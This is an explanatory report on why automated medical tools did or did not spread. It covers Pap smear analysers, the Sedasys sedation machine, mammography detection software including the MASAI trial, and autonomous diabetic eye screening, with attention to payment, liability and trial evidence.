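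In a test on 1,247 smears, PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones. The FDA later let the company advertise that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times as many missed abnormalities as re-examining the same number of slides by hand, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. Few slides read as normal contain a missed abnormality, so even a large multiple can mean few extra cases. In one direct comparison, PAPNET found only one more abnormal smear than manual re-examination for every 913 slides. Each abnormal smear it found cost about $33,800, compared with about $1,065 by hand.

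The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems' Launching Papnet Analyzer Dec. 1* reported that Neuromedical charged laboratories $18 a slide for PAPNET and expected patients to pay about $35. For most of the 1990s, Medicare paid a laboratory only about $7 for the original reading. Unless the woman or her insurer paid extra, the laboratory had to spend more than twice what it had earned on a slide to have PAPNET check it.

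The lawsuits could also deter laboratories from buying PAPNET. If enough careful laboratories bought it, a lawyer could argue that going without it fell below the standard of care, so laboratory managers had some reason to prefer that no one did. A laboratory that bought it would also produce images of cells its technician had passed over, which could be used against it in court, much like the AI flag in Bernstein's mock trials. It is unclear how many managers reasoned this way. Citeline's *The Twisted Tale of Automated Pap Smear Screening* gives a simpler reason for their caution, which is that the makers had not shown that automation saved money or greatly improved a test whose error rate most laboratories already thought low.

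The experience of a rival, Cytyc, also suggests that money mattered more than fear of lawsuits. Cytyc sold a new way of preparing slides to the same laboratories, which faced the same lawsuits. Citeline's *Progress in Cervical Cancer Screening* reported that Cytyc was winning attractive payment from insurers while Neuromedical struggled to keep laboratories interested. The comparison is imperfect because a better slide also helps the technician directly.

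Neuromedical had the most successful diagnostics IPO of 1995. It filed for bankruptcy in March 1999, and two competitors arranged to split its intellectual property for about $12 million, according to In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star*. FDA records list the approval as withdrawn in 2009.

### AutoPap and the slides nobody read

NeoPath's AutoPap went further than PAPNET, in two steps. The FDA first approved it in September 1995 for quality control, to choose which normal slides a laboratory should re-examine. In March 1996 the federal agency that enforced the laboratory rules confirmed that laboratories could use it for this (In Vivo, 1996). AutoPap could therefore take over part of a task that the law already required, whereas PAPNET was an additional expense.

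NeoPath's larger aim was for AutoPap to read slides first and file some as normal without human review. The share is usually given as up to a quarter. The FDA's advisory panel rejected the idea in September 1996. NeoPath returned with data on about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. In January 1998 the panel voted 8 to 0 in favour, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neopath Autopap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. The FDA approved this use in May.

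The trial that supported the approval covered more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories. AutoPap missed fewer abnormal smears and raised fewer false alarms than ordinary practice, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. For the slides it filed by itself, AutoPap worked as autonomous AI, though it was not called that, about twenty years before IDx-DR.

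The 100-slide limit made this valuable. If AutoPap cleared a quarter of the slides, a laboratory could accept about a third more with the same staff. But liability was a reason not to rely on it, because a laboratory sued over a cleared slide would have to defend a report that no person had made, and it could not blame a technician's lapse.

Neither rule seems to have determined how AutoPap fared. NeoPath aimed its first sales at the five or six largest laboratories, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neopath Targeting Autopap 300 QC Cervical Cytology Reader to 5-6 Largest Labs*. This suggests that smaller laboratories lacked the volume to justify a machine. The FDA had also approved AutoPap only for conventional smears, just as Cytyc was persuading laboratories to prepare their slides differently. AutoPap still outlasted PAPNET, and FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record now lists BD Diagnostics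 as AutoPap's owner.

Later products gave the technician a role again. Hologic's *The ThinPrep® Integrated Imager* describes a system that finds the parts of a slide most worth examining and moves the microscope to them for a person to judge. In the same years, manufacturers of mammography software also sold their products as a second look for a human reader.

### How Sedasys worked

For a colonoscopy in the United States, a nurse could sedate the patient with midazolam and an opioid under the gastroenterologist's direction, but this left patients groggy for hours. An anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist could instead give propofol, which wears off within minutes but can stop a patient's breathing. Propofol's label reserves it for people trained in general anaesthesia. Sedasys, an automated system from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon, was meant to let a gastroenterologist and a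 nurse give propofol safely.

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes how Sedasys worked. The clinician entered a dose rate. Sedasys calculated a first dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It tracked oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and every few minutes a recorded voice and a vibrating handset prompted the patient to squeeze the handset. If oxygen fell or breathing slowed, Sedasys automatically supplied more oxygen and reduced or stopped the drug, but only a clinician could raise the dose.

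Ethicon tested Sedasys on 1,000 patients at eight centres in 2007, against midazolam and an opioid.

| Result | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy patients whose oxygen fell too low | 5% | 15% |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction during colonoscopy, out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| All patients sedated more deeply than intended | 2.4% | 1.0% |

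The last row caused the trouble because deep sedation is the danger that propofol's label is meant to prevent. The gap rests on 12 patients in one group and 5 in the other, so chance could explain it, and no Sedasys patient suffered a serious adverse event.

### A refusal, then approval with conditions

The FDA's advisory panel backed Sedasys by 8 votes to 2 in May 2009, but the FDA rejected it in 2010. The agency objected that the deep sedation did not justify letting a wider group of staff give propofol, and that nobody had tested whether Ethicon's training would enable them to handle it. It also asked for data with anaesthesiologists in the control group. Johnson & Johnson replied that the FDA had never raised this before, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*. The company's complaint may have been fair, but the trial had not shown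 that Sedasys was as safe as an anaesthesiologist with propofol, only that it was better than midazolam in several respects.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists had raised similar concerns and welcomed the refusal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. Ethicon appealed, then withdrew the appeal shortly before a hearing in December 2011 (FDA, 2011) and negotiated instead.

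The May 2013 approval covered only minimal to moderate sedation for colonoscopies and upper endoscopies (examinations of the gullet and stomach) in adults who were healthy or had mild disease. One trained team member had to watch the sedation and do nothing else. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site, ready to help in an emergency.

The FDA was willing to drop that last condition if two further studies went well. One needed 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would keep the condition. The other needed 7,430 patients, and two rescues by an anaesthesia professional would also keep it. Ethicon finished neither study. The alarm study stopped after 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

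### Why so few hospitals bought it

Four American hospitals were using Sedasys in May 2015, according to *Sedation device could replace doctors* (Americus Times-Recorder, 2015), and *The Next-Generation Anesthesia Machines* (AORN) reported five that July. Johnson & Johnson withdrew the device in March 2016, saying it wanted to concentrate on faster-growing products (Gapinski, *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*). The company was already cutting about 3,000 jobs from its device business.

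Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, while an anaesthesiologist cost $600 to $2,000, according to Robohub's *Sedasys a robotic anesthesiologist* (2013). Insurers paid for an anaesthesiologist as a separate service but treated sedation by the gastroenterologist's own team as part of the colonoscopy. A hospital that switched to Sedasys therefore saved the insurer hundreds of dollars and took on a new cost itself. Lin, La Selva and colleagues write in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (2017) that endoscopy practices had significant financial incentives to keep anaesthesia staff giving the propofol.

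The hospitals that did buy it fit this explanation. Virginia Mason in Seattle, where Lin and colleagues worked, and the gastroenterologist at ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio had both been using midazolam. The gastroenterologist had struggled to find an anaesthesiologist. Neither hospital had much anaesthesia income from these patients to lose.

Sedasys could cost a hospital more than it saved in staff overtime. Virginia Mason used it for 2,677 colonoscopies in a year. Patients left the recovery room after 31 minutes on average, down from 45.6, and the hospital saved over $14,000 a month in overtime. At $150 per procedure, Sedasys would have cost about $33,000 a month. A hospital could make up the difference by treating more patients, but only if it had patients waiting. Toledo hoped to add two or three a day to the 15 in each of its colonoscopy suites.

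Sedasys's performance also mattered. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame a dosing schedule too slow for quick examinations, the machine's inability to deepen sedation on its own, and its approval for no more than moderate sedation. Before the launch, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) had warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that patients frequently need deep sedation. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since all five of these critics are physicians, Mahmoud and Mason are anaesthesiologists, and several of Lin's co-authors had consulted for Sedasys. But even Lin and colleagues found upper endoscopy harder to manage with the machine than colonoscopy.

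Some of these faults came from the rules. According to NCSES's *Case study*, a US government analysis of failed innovations, the machine could lower the dose but not raise it because of a safety measure added to win approval. The requirement for anaesthesia staff on site was probably a small burden for hospitals, which already have them in the building, but a stand-alone clinic would have had to pay someone to wait. In Virginia Mason's year of colonoscopies, a gastroenterologist urgently called an anaesthesiologist once, and the patient recovered before the anaesthesiologist had to intervene.

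The effect of the anaesthesiologists' opposition is harder to determine. Their society lobbied for years, then stopped trying to block Sedasys and pressed for restrictive guidelines. The FDA's conditions gave the society much of what it wanted, but the agency could have reached them from the trial data alone. Resistance inside hospitals was more direct. The administrator who brought Sedasys to Toledo had to overcome objections from his own staff.

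Liability probably did less to hold Sedasys back. Premarket approval protected Johnson & Johnson from most state-law claims, so the likely defendants were the gastroenterologist and the hospital, who were already responsible for sedation with midazolam. They could also point out in court that the FDA had approved Sedasys as a way for people without anaesthesia training to give propofol.

Towards the end of 2016, Virginia Mason's gastroenterologists began giving propofol without the automated sedation machine, using ordinary hospital infusion pumps instead. A nurse controlled the rate under the same dosing and safety protocol, and they had soon treated more than 200 patients this way. Because no anaesthesiologist gave the drug and no machine limited the dose, their use of propofol was now off-label, which is generally allowed for doctors.

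## Breast screening software in the United States and Europe

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. About five in every 1,000 show a cancer that a radiologist can find, so radiologists, like Pap smear technicians, look mostly at normal images. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, while many European programmes use two. This difference existed before the software and largely determined what radiologists in each place could use it for.

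The first generation of this software, computer-aided detection (CAD), reached the American market in 1998, when the FDA gave premarket approval to R2 Technology's system. CAD analysed a digitised mammogram and marked suspicious spots. The radiologist read the mammogram first, then re-examined the marked areas before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. CAD assisted the radiologist, who still signed the report and was the likely defendant if a cancer was missed.

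### Medicare's add-on payment

Three years after the approval, radiologists were using CAD on fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms, although Congress had passed a law in 2000 requiring Medicare to cover it. Health Imaging's *AIM* reports that manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical to early marketing and lobbied for it, and that members of Congress may have feared seeming to deny women an advance against breast cancer. Congress had also closed its technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to check the medical evidence.

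Medicare paid for CAD through an add-on code, which a practice billed on top of the mammogram. The code's description included a further review by a physician, so Medicare did not pay for the software's marks alone. In March 2003 CMS raised the add-on to $19.13, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Of this, $15.82 was the technical fee, which went to whoever owned the equipment, and $3.31 was for the radiologist's further review. The radiologist therefore got less than a fifth of the fee, whereas the doctor who reads an ECG gets over half. A practice that owned its equipment and screened 2,000 Medicare patients a year would have earned about $38,000 annually from the add-on.

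CAD then spread quickly. Among Medicare patients aged 68 to 89, its share of screening mammograms rose from 4.8 per cent in 2001 to 26.9 per cent in 2003, according to Health Imaging. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) used Medicare claims to put the share at 39 per cent in 2004 and 74 per cent in 2008. AJMC gives 79.7 per cent for 2009.

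### What CAD did for patients

Two large comparisons tested CAD in ordinary American clinics. A team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published the first in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms taken from 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the clinics adopted CAD during those years, so the team could compare results at those clinics before and after the change.

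The second comparison, published in 2015, covered digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 for 323,973 women at 66 clinics. Radiologists read 495,818 of the mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers the radiologist caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared.

| Measure | Seven clinics before CAD | Same clinics after CAD | Digital, without CAD | Digital, with CAD |
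|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the seven clinics, CAD led to more false alarms and a fifth more biopsies. Fenton's team estimated that the clinics recalled about 157 more women and performed 15 more biopsies for each additional cancer found. Sensitivity also rose, but this could be due to chance because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer.

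These clinics were new to CAD and mostly used film, but that probably doesn't explain why the software failed to increase the number of cancers found. The digital comparison showed no gain either, even after the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, although the extra false alarms had gone. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3 per cent of cancers with it and 89.6 per cent without it. They may have relaxed when the software marked nothing, but this was a subgroup result and the mammograms were not randomly assigned.

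CAD increased diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that often never become dangerous. The ASCO Post reports an estimate that using CAD on every Medicare screening mammogram would lead to 1,118 more patients a year being treated for DCIS. It would also cost Medicare more than $67 million a year, adding about 7 per cent to its spending on mammography screening.

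Some evidence favoured CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 comparison by the radiologist Gromet, which found that CAD helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small rise in recalls. Gromet also argued that practices had a reason other than money to use CAD, because most in the United States could not afford or find a second reader and CAD was the nearest substitute.

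### Why American radiologists adopted CAD

Payment explains the timing of CAD's adoption better than evidence does. CAD had been on sale for three years but was little used until Medicare began paying for it, and use then rose more than fivefold in two years. The favourable evidence then came mainly from tests on selected mammograms, and use kept rising after Fenton's results appeared. In 2008, private offices, which can keep the technical fee as well as the professional one, used CAD on 81 per cent of Medicare screening mammograms, while hospitals used it on 70 per cent.

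The add-on payment made buying CAD much easier to justify. *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010) reports that some radiologists doubted a business concern would have much influence on the decision. They may be right about their own motives, but a radiologist who thought CAD might help still needed someone to buy it.

The switch from film to digital mammography also helped CAD spread, since digital images did not need scanning first, but it probably mattered more later. In one large group of American clinics, only 5 per cent of screening mammograms in 2003 were both digital and read with CAD, so much of the early growth in CAD use was probably on film.

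As with PAPNET, fear of lawsuits could have led clinics to buy CAD or to avoid it, and the adoption figures cannot separate the two effects.

By 2015 Medicare's add-on payment for computer-aided detection (CAD) had fallen to about $7, while many private insurers still paid more than $20. In January 2017 the AMA replaced the separate CAD codes with new mammography codes that include CAD, according to a notice to doctors from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). A clinic now earns the same for a mammogram whether or not it uses CAD.

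Clinics did not necessarily stop using computer-aided detection (CAD) when the fee for it ended. HospiMedica's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017) describes surveys of a random sample of 400 clinics in 2008, 2011 and 2016, which found that CAD use continued despite its limited accuracy. The last survey came just before the new billing codes, but the fee was already much smaller by then. Once a clinic has bought the software and made it part of its routine, running it on one more mammogram costs little.

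### Charging women for the newer AI

Newer mammography software is trained on large collections of images and performs better than CAD did, but it has no equivalent of the $19 add-on. In January 2024, KFF Health News' *Mammography AI Can Cost Patients Extra. Is It Worth It?* reported that the FDA had authorised roughly two dozen AI products for mammograms and that radiologists had no billing code to charge insurers for them. The 2017 change may make a new fee harder to obtain, because the basic mammography code already includes computer detection.

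Some companies charge the patient instead. RadNet, a chain of imaging centres, began offering an AI reading for $60 in 2023 and later cut the price to $40, according to Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service*. Rayus also charges $40. SimonMed charges $50, or $90 for a version that also looks for signs of heart disease in the arteries of the breast. About 40 per cent of RadNet's patients pay. The programme brought in roughly $4 million in the first quarter of 2025, equivalent to about 100,000 women paying $40 each.

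The evidence that the software benefits these women is less settled than the advertising suggests. In RadNet's test, 18 radiologists read 240 images with and without the software, and all of them did better with it. CAD had also done well in tests on selected images. Radiology Business cites later research in which RadNet's add-on raised the likelihood of detecting a cancer by 21 per cent, but women who choose to pay for it may differ from those who decline. Etta Pisano of the American College of Radiology told KFF Health News that the benefit to an individual woman was still ambiguous.

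Practices affiliated with Massachusetts General Hospital do not charge for AI, because only women who could afford the fee would get it. In October 2026, the radiologist Amy Patel warned in Diagnostic Imaging's *Could AI Deepen the Disparities with Breast Imaging Access?* that the lack of reimbursement could worsen inequality. Hall (2026) reports in *The Reading Room Podcast* that breast radiologists were still debating whether patients should pay at all.

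### The second reader in Europe

European programmes had a different use for the software because they already paid for a second reader. Two radiologists generally read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements. A British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), reports that a second reader increases the number of cancers found by 4 to 14 per cent, and that double reading was standard in at least 12 European countries. European guidelines recommend double reading, but a shortage of experienced readers makes it hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

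If software takes over one of the two readings, a radiologist still looks at every mammogram and signs the result, so no one has to license a machine to practise medicine. In a publicly run programme such as Sweden's or England's, the body that buys the software also pays the radiologists, so it benefits when the software saves them time. With Sedasys, the hospital bought the machine but the insurer kept the saving.

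Liability is also less of an obstacle in Sweden and England. Sweden compensates patients for avoidable injuries through an insurance scheme that does not require proof of negligence, and in England the National Health Service (NHS) pays negligence claims against its hospital staff. A Swedish or English radiologist who works with AI in place of a colleague therefore faces less personal risk than an American radiologist would.

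The 2008 trial randomly assigned 31,057 women to test whether CAD could replace the second reader. A single reader using CAD found almost as many cancers as two readers but recalled slightly more women. Britain nonetheless kept two readers. American clinics had adopted CAD on weaker evidence, but they could earn an extra fee and had no second reader to replace.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for replacing a reader with newer AI comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. Between April 2021 and December 2022, her team randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's public screening programme 1:1 to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.

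In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, much as CAD had done. In the other group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

The team's first safety check covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. In the full trial, AI-supported reading found 29 per cent more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

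The main outcome took longer because it concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and a drop in their number is a better sign of benefit than a rise in cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The table also includes the detection figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

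| Result | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large or locally advanced interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was at most 20 per cent higher than with double reading, and the result met that standard. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be a substantial improvement or a modest deterioration. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, which is the best single estimate but could easily be due to chance.

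The gain in sensitivity has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or roughly seven additional detections for each interval cancer avoided. Some of the other six might have been found at the next screening, when treatment could be harder, and others might never have caused the woman any problems, in which case finding them did harm.

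The European panel thinks the benefit is probably real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, although some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to matter. Following the same women through later screening rounds would help test this, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find next time.

MASAI also changed two things at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from sending high-risk mammograms to two readers who knew the score. This hardly matters to a programme deciding whether to copy the whole arrangement, but it matters more to an American clinic that would use only the marks.

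### Readings saved per 1,000 women

Double reading takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, not counting the meetings that settle disagreements. A 44 per cent cut leaves 1,120 readings, the same number as there would be if 880 women had one reader and the other 120 had two. The table applies the same arithmetic to other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Readings per 1,000 women | Change from the country's usual practice | Radiologist sees every mammogram? |
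|---|---|---|---|
| Europe: two readers | 2,000 | None | Yes |
| Europe: MASAI's rule | 1,120 | 880 fewer | Yes |
| Europe: AI replaces one reader for everyone | 1,000, plus any for disagreements | Up to 1,000 fewer | Yes |
| US: one reader, with or without software | 1,000 | None | Yes |
| US: MASAI's rule | 1,120 | 120 more | Yes |
| US: software clears a quarter alone | 750 | 250 fewer | No |

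At MASAI's detection rates, radiologists find one cancer per 175 readings instead of one per 400. An American practice that copied the Swedish rule would need 12 per cent more readings than it does now. It might find more cancers, but no one pays for the second reading. It could save readings only by letting software clear some mammograms alone, as AutoPap did with Pap smears. That would require a product authorised for that use and an insurer willing to pay for a mammogram that no radiologist had interpreted, and the radiologist would lose the fee for interpreting it.

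Constance Lehman of Harvard Medical School told KFF Health News that nobody could yet say whether MASAI's results would carry over to the United States. One reason for caution is that the trial compared AI-supported screening with reading by two radiologists, while most American women's mammograms are read by only one.

### From trials to national programmes

Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University, and more are likely to follow. In Denmark, screening found 17 per cent more cancers after the introduction of AI than before, with 34 per cent less reading work and 32 per cent fewer false positives. The European panel cites these figures alongside a German study in which detection rose by 18 per cent. Neither study randomised women, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gains.

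Germany has had less opportunity to save radiologists' time with AI because its programme requires two independent radiologists to read each mammogram, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. In that study, AI supported both readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another German project that added AI to the two radiologists. These arrangements can find more cancers, but replacing a reader would require changing the programme's rules.

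Software updates can change how MASAI's rule works in practice. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared an older version with a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist would see falls from about 13 per cent to 6.5 per cent. An update could also raise that share, so a programme that drops its second reader needs to test each new version.

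England is still gathering evidence through a trial called Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), for which the NHS began recruiting in November 2026. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes it as the largest of its kind. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026), and researchers will assess mammograms at 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). AI will replace one of the two specialists who normally read each mammogram, according to a Serbian news report, *Britanski zdravstveni servis zvanično uvodi veštačku inteligenciju u dijagnostici raka dojke* (2026).

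Evidence has played a larger part in Europe than it did in the spread of CAD in America. Sweden ran a randomised trial inside its own programme, and England is running a larger one even after Sweden's succeeded. But the shortage of radiologists gave these programmes a strong reason to want a favourable result. Many Swedish regions had already begun using AI, based on the earlier findings on detection and workload, by the time Lund University announced the interval-cancer results.

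## Automated screening for diabetic eye disease

Since 2018, American clinics have been able to test patients for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist looking at the images, whereas a radiologist still looks at every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The disease damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so medical societies recommend a yearly eye exam. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to that schedule (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*).

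The software threatens few doctors' incomes because so many patients skip the exam, and an eye doctor earns nothing from a patient who never comes. This differs from cardiology, where a cardiologist loses a fee when no doctor reads an ECG. If a family doctor's clinic runs the eye test and finds disease, the eye doctor gains a patient.

### How IDx-DR examines an eye

IDx-DR, which its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells as LumineticsCore, was the first system authorised to do this. An assistant with four hours' training photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic nerve and once on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Software checks within seconds whether the four photographs are clear and show the right areas, and the assistant retakes any that fail. After three failed attempts, the patient gets drops to widen the pupils and the assistant tries up to three more times.

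A second algorithm then searches the photographs for signs of retinopathy, such as bulges in tiny blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It has separate detectors for different signs and combines their outputs to report whether it detected "more than mild" retinopathy. If it did, the patient goes to an eye specialist; if not, the patient repeats the test in a year. Anyone whose photographs remain unusable needs an ordinary eye exam.

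Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues tested IDx-DR in 2017 on 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them without knowing the software's result. Among the 819 patients with usable results from both the software and the readers, IDx-DR caught 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and its specificity 90.7 per cent, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent.

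The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end. Forty patients had no complete expert grading. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and most of the patients it missed had less advanced disease. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33 to 73 per cent of cases, measured against the same grading standard, so the software compares well with the exam it replaces.

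The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through the De Novo route. The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and specifies a single camera, the tabletop Topcon NW400. The trial had excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or past retinal surgery, who should see a specialist anyway.

### EyeArt and AEYE

Once IDx-DR was on the market, competitors could use it as a predicate for 510(k) clearance. Eyenuk's EyeArt followed in 2020. AEYE Health later received two clearances for AEYE-DS, one with the same Topcon camera and one with a handheld camera. In the table, EyeArt's figures come from *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024), and AEYE-DS's come from *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026).

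| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| EyeArt | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| AEYE-DS, tabletop camera | 93% | 91% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera | 93% | 89% |

These figures come from separate trials with different patients, and the margins of error for IDx-DR and AEYE-DS overlap. EyeArt also raises more false alarms in wider use. In a pooled analysis of 17 studies reported by Eyes On Eyecare (2025), its specificity was 81 per cent, so it would refer almost one in five patients without the disease.

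The practical differences may matter more to a clinic. AEYE-DS needs one photograph per eye, and about 12 per cent of patients in its first trial needed drops, against 24 per cent with IDx-DR. Dvey-Aharon and several co-authors, who work for AEYE, write that an IDx-DR exam can take up to 30 minutes and that only eye-care providers can give the drops. The second claim is doubtful, since patients in the IDx-DR trial received drops at primary care sites. Digital Diagnostics has since developed its own handheld version, LumineticsGo, which also takes one photograph per eye, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

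### Who answers for a wrong result

HeartWise's licence left medical decisions to the Alabama clinic. Digital Diagnostics, by contrast, accepts liability for its software's results by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". Abràmoff has argued that family doctors should not be held responsible for a diagnosis they aren't trained to make. He thinks the maker should be, provided the clinic uses the product properly and within its label. Digital Diagnostics has said that it carries malpractice insurance to cover this liability.

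The AMA adopted a similar position in 2019. Its policy is that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses because they are best placed to manage it. This includes carrying insurance and stating in their agreements with users that they accept liability. The AMA has no power to enforce the policy on developers.

Accepting liability for IDx-DR probably costs little. In AEYE's first trial, 12.3 per cent of patients had more than mild retinopathy. If IDx-DR screened 1,000 patients with the same rate of disease, it would refer about 189, of whom 107 would have the disease, and clear about 811, of whom 16 would have it. Few of those 16 would be in immediate danger, and most would have another chance to be diagnosed at their next annual exam. A patient who sued would have to show that the delay itself caused some loss of sight.

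The clinic's staff must still choose patients who fit the label, take the photographs as instructed, pass on the result and arrange the referral. They also have to explain what a clear result covers, since it does not mean that the patient's eyes are healthy. In the trial, IDx-DR gave a clear result to 6 of 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma and to 13 of 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration, because its makers had not designed it to find either disease.

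A patient can still sue the clinic despite the contract, which only lets the clinic recover its costs from the maker, if the maker can pay.

### How Medicare arrived at its price

Before 2021, clinics billed the exam under the code for retinal photographs, 92250, and could properly claim only the technical part because no physician interpreted the photographs. The AMA's code for the automated exam, 92229, took effect in January 2021.

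CMS then had to price a service that did not fit its formula. The formula counts physicians' work, staff time, supplies and equipment, but this service involves no physician work and its main cost is the software company's charge. An AMA committee suggested counting $25 per exam for the software, according to *AI Assesses CMS Pricing History of 92229* (2026), a machine-written account that its publisher labels unverified. CMS declined and left the price to the regional contractors that process Medicare claims.

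Medicare contractors' prices for AI screening varied almost twofold. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code* lists $55 from one contractor and $54.51 from two others, but $29.45 in Ohio and $28.42 in Kentucky, which had the fifth-highest rate of adult diabetes in the country. The academy, which represents eye doctors, had recommended the higher price. It wanted Medicare to pay more for a machine that did part of its members' work, whereas anaesthesiologists had lobbied against Sedasys.

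For 2022, CMS set a national price of about $46 for the automated exam. It based this on the value of a code for modifying a contact lens, a service that had little in common with the exam except a similar total cost. The 2026 rate is $46.76, according to Optos' *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data* (2026). Medicare pays $30.39 when a physician reads the photographs remotely, less than it pays for the automated reading.

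Medicare's rate for the exam will probably fall slightly in 2027. Blake (2026) reports in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* that CMS will cut the value of each payment unit from $33.40 to $32.63. This would lower the rate to about $45.68 if the exam's number of units stays the same.

### What a clinic needs to break even

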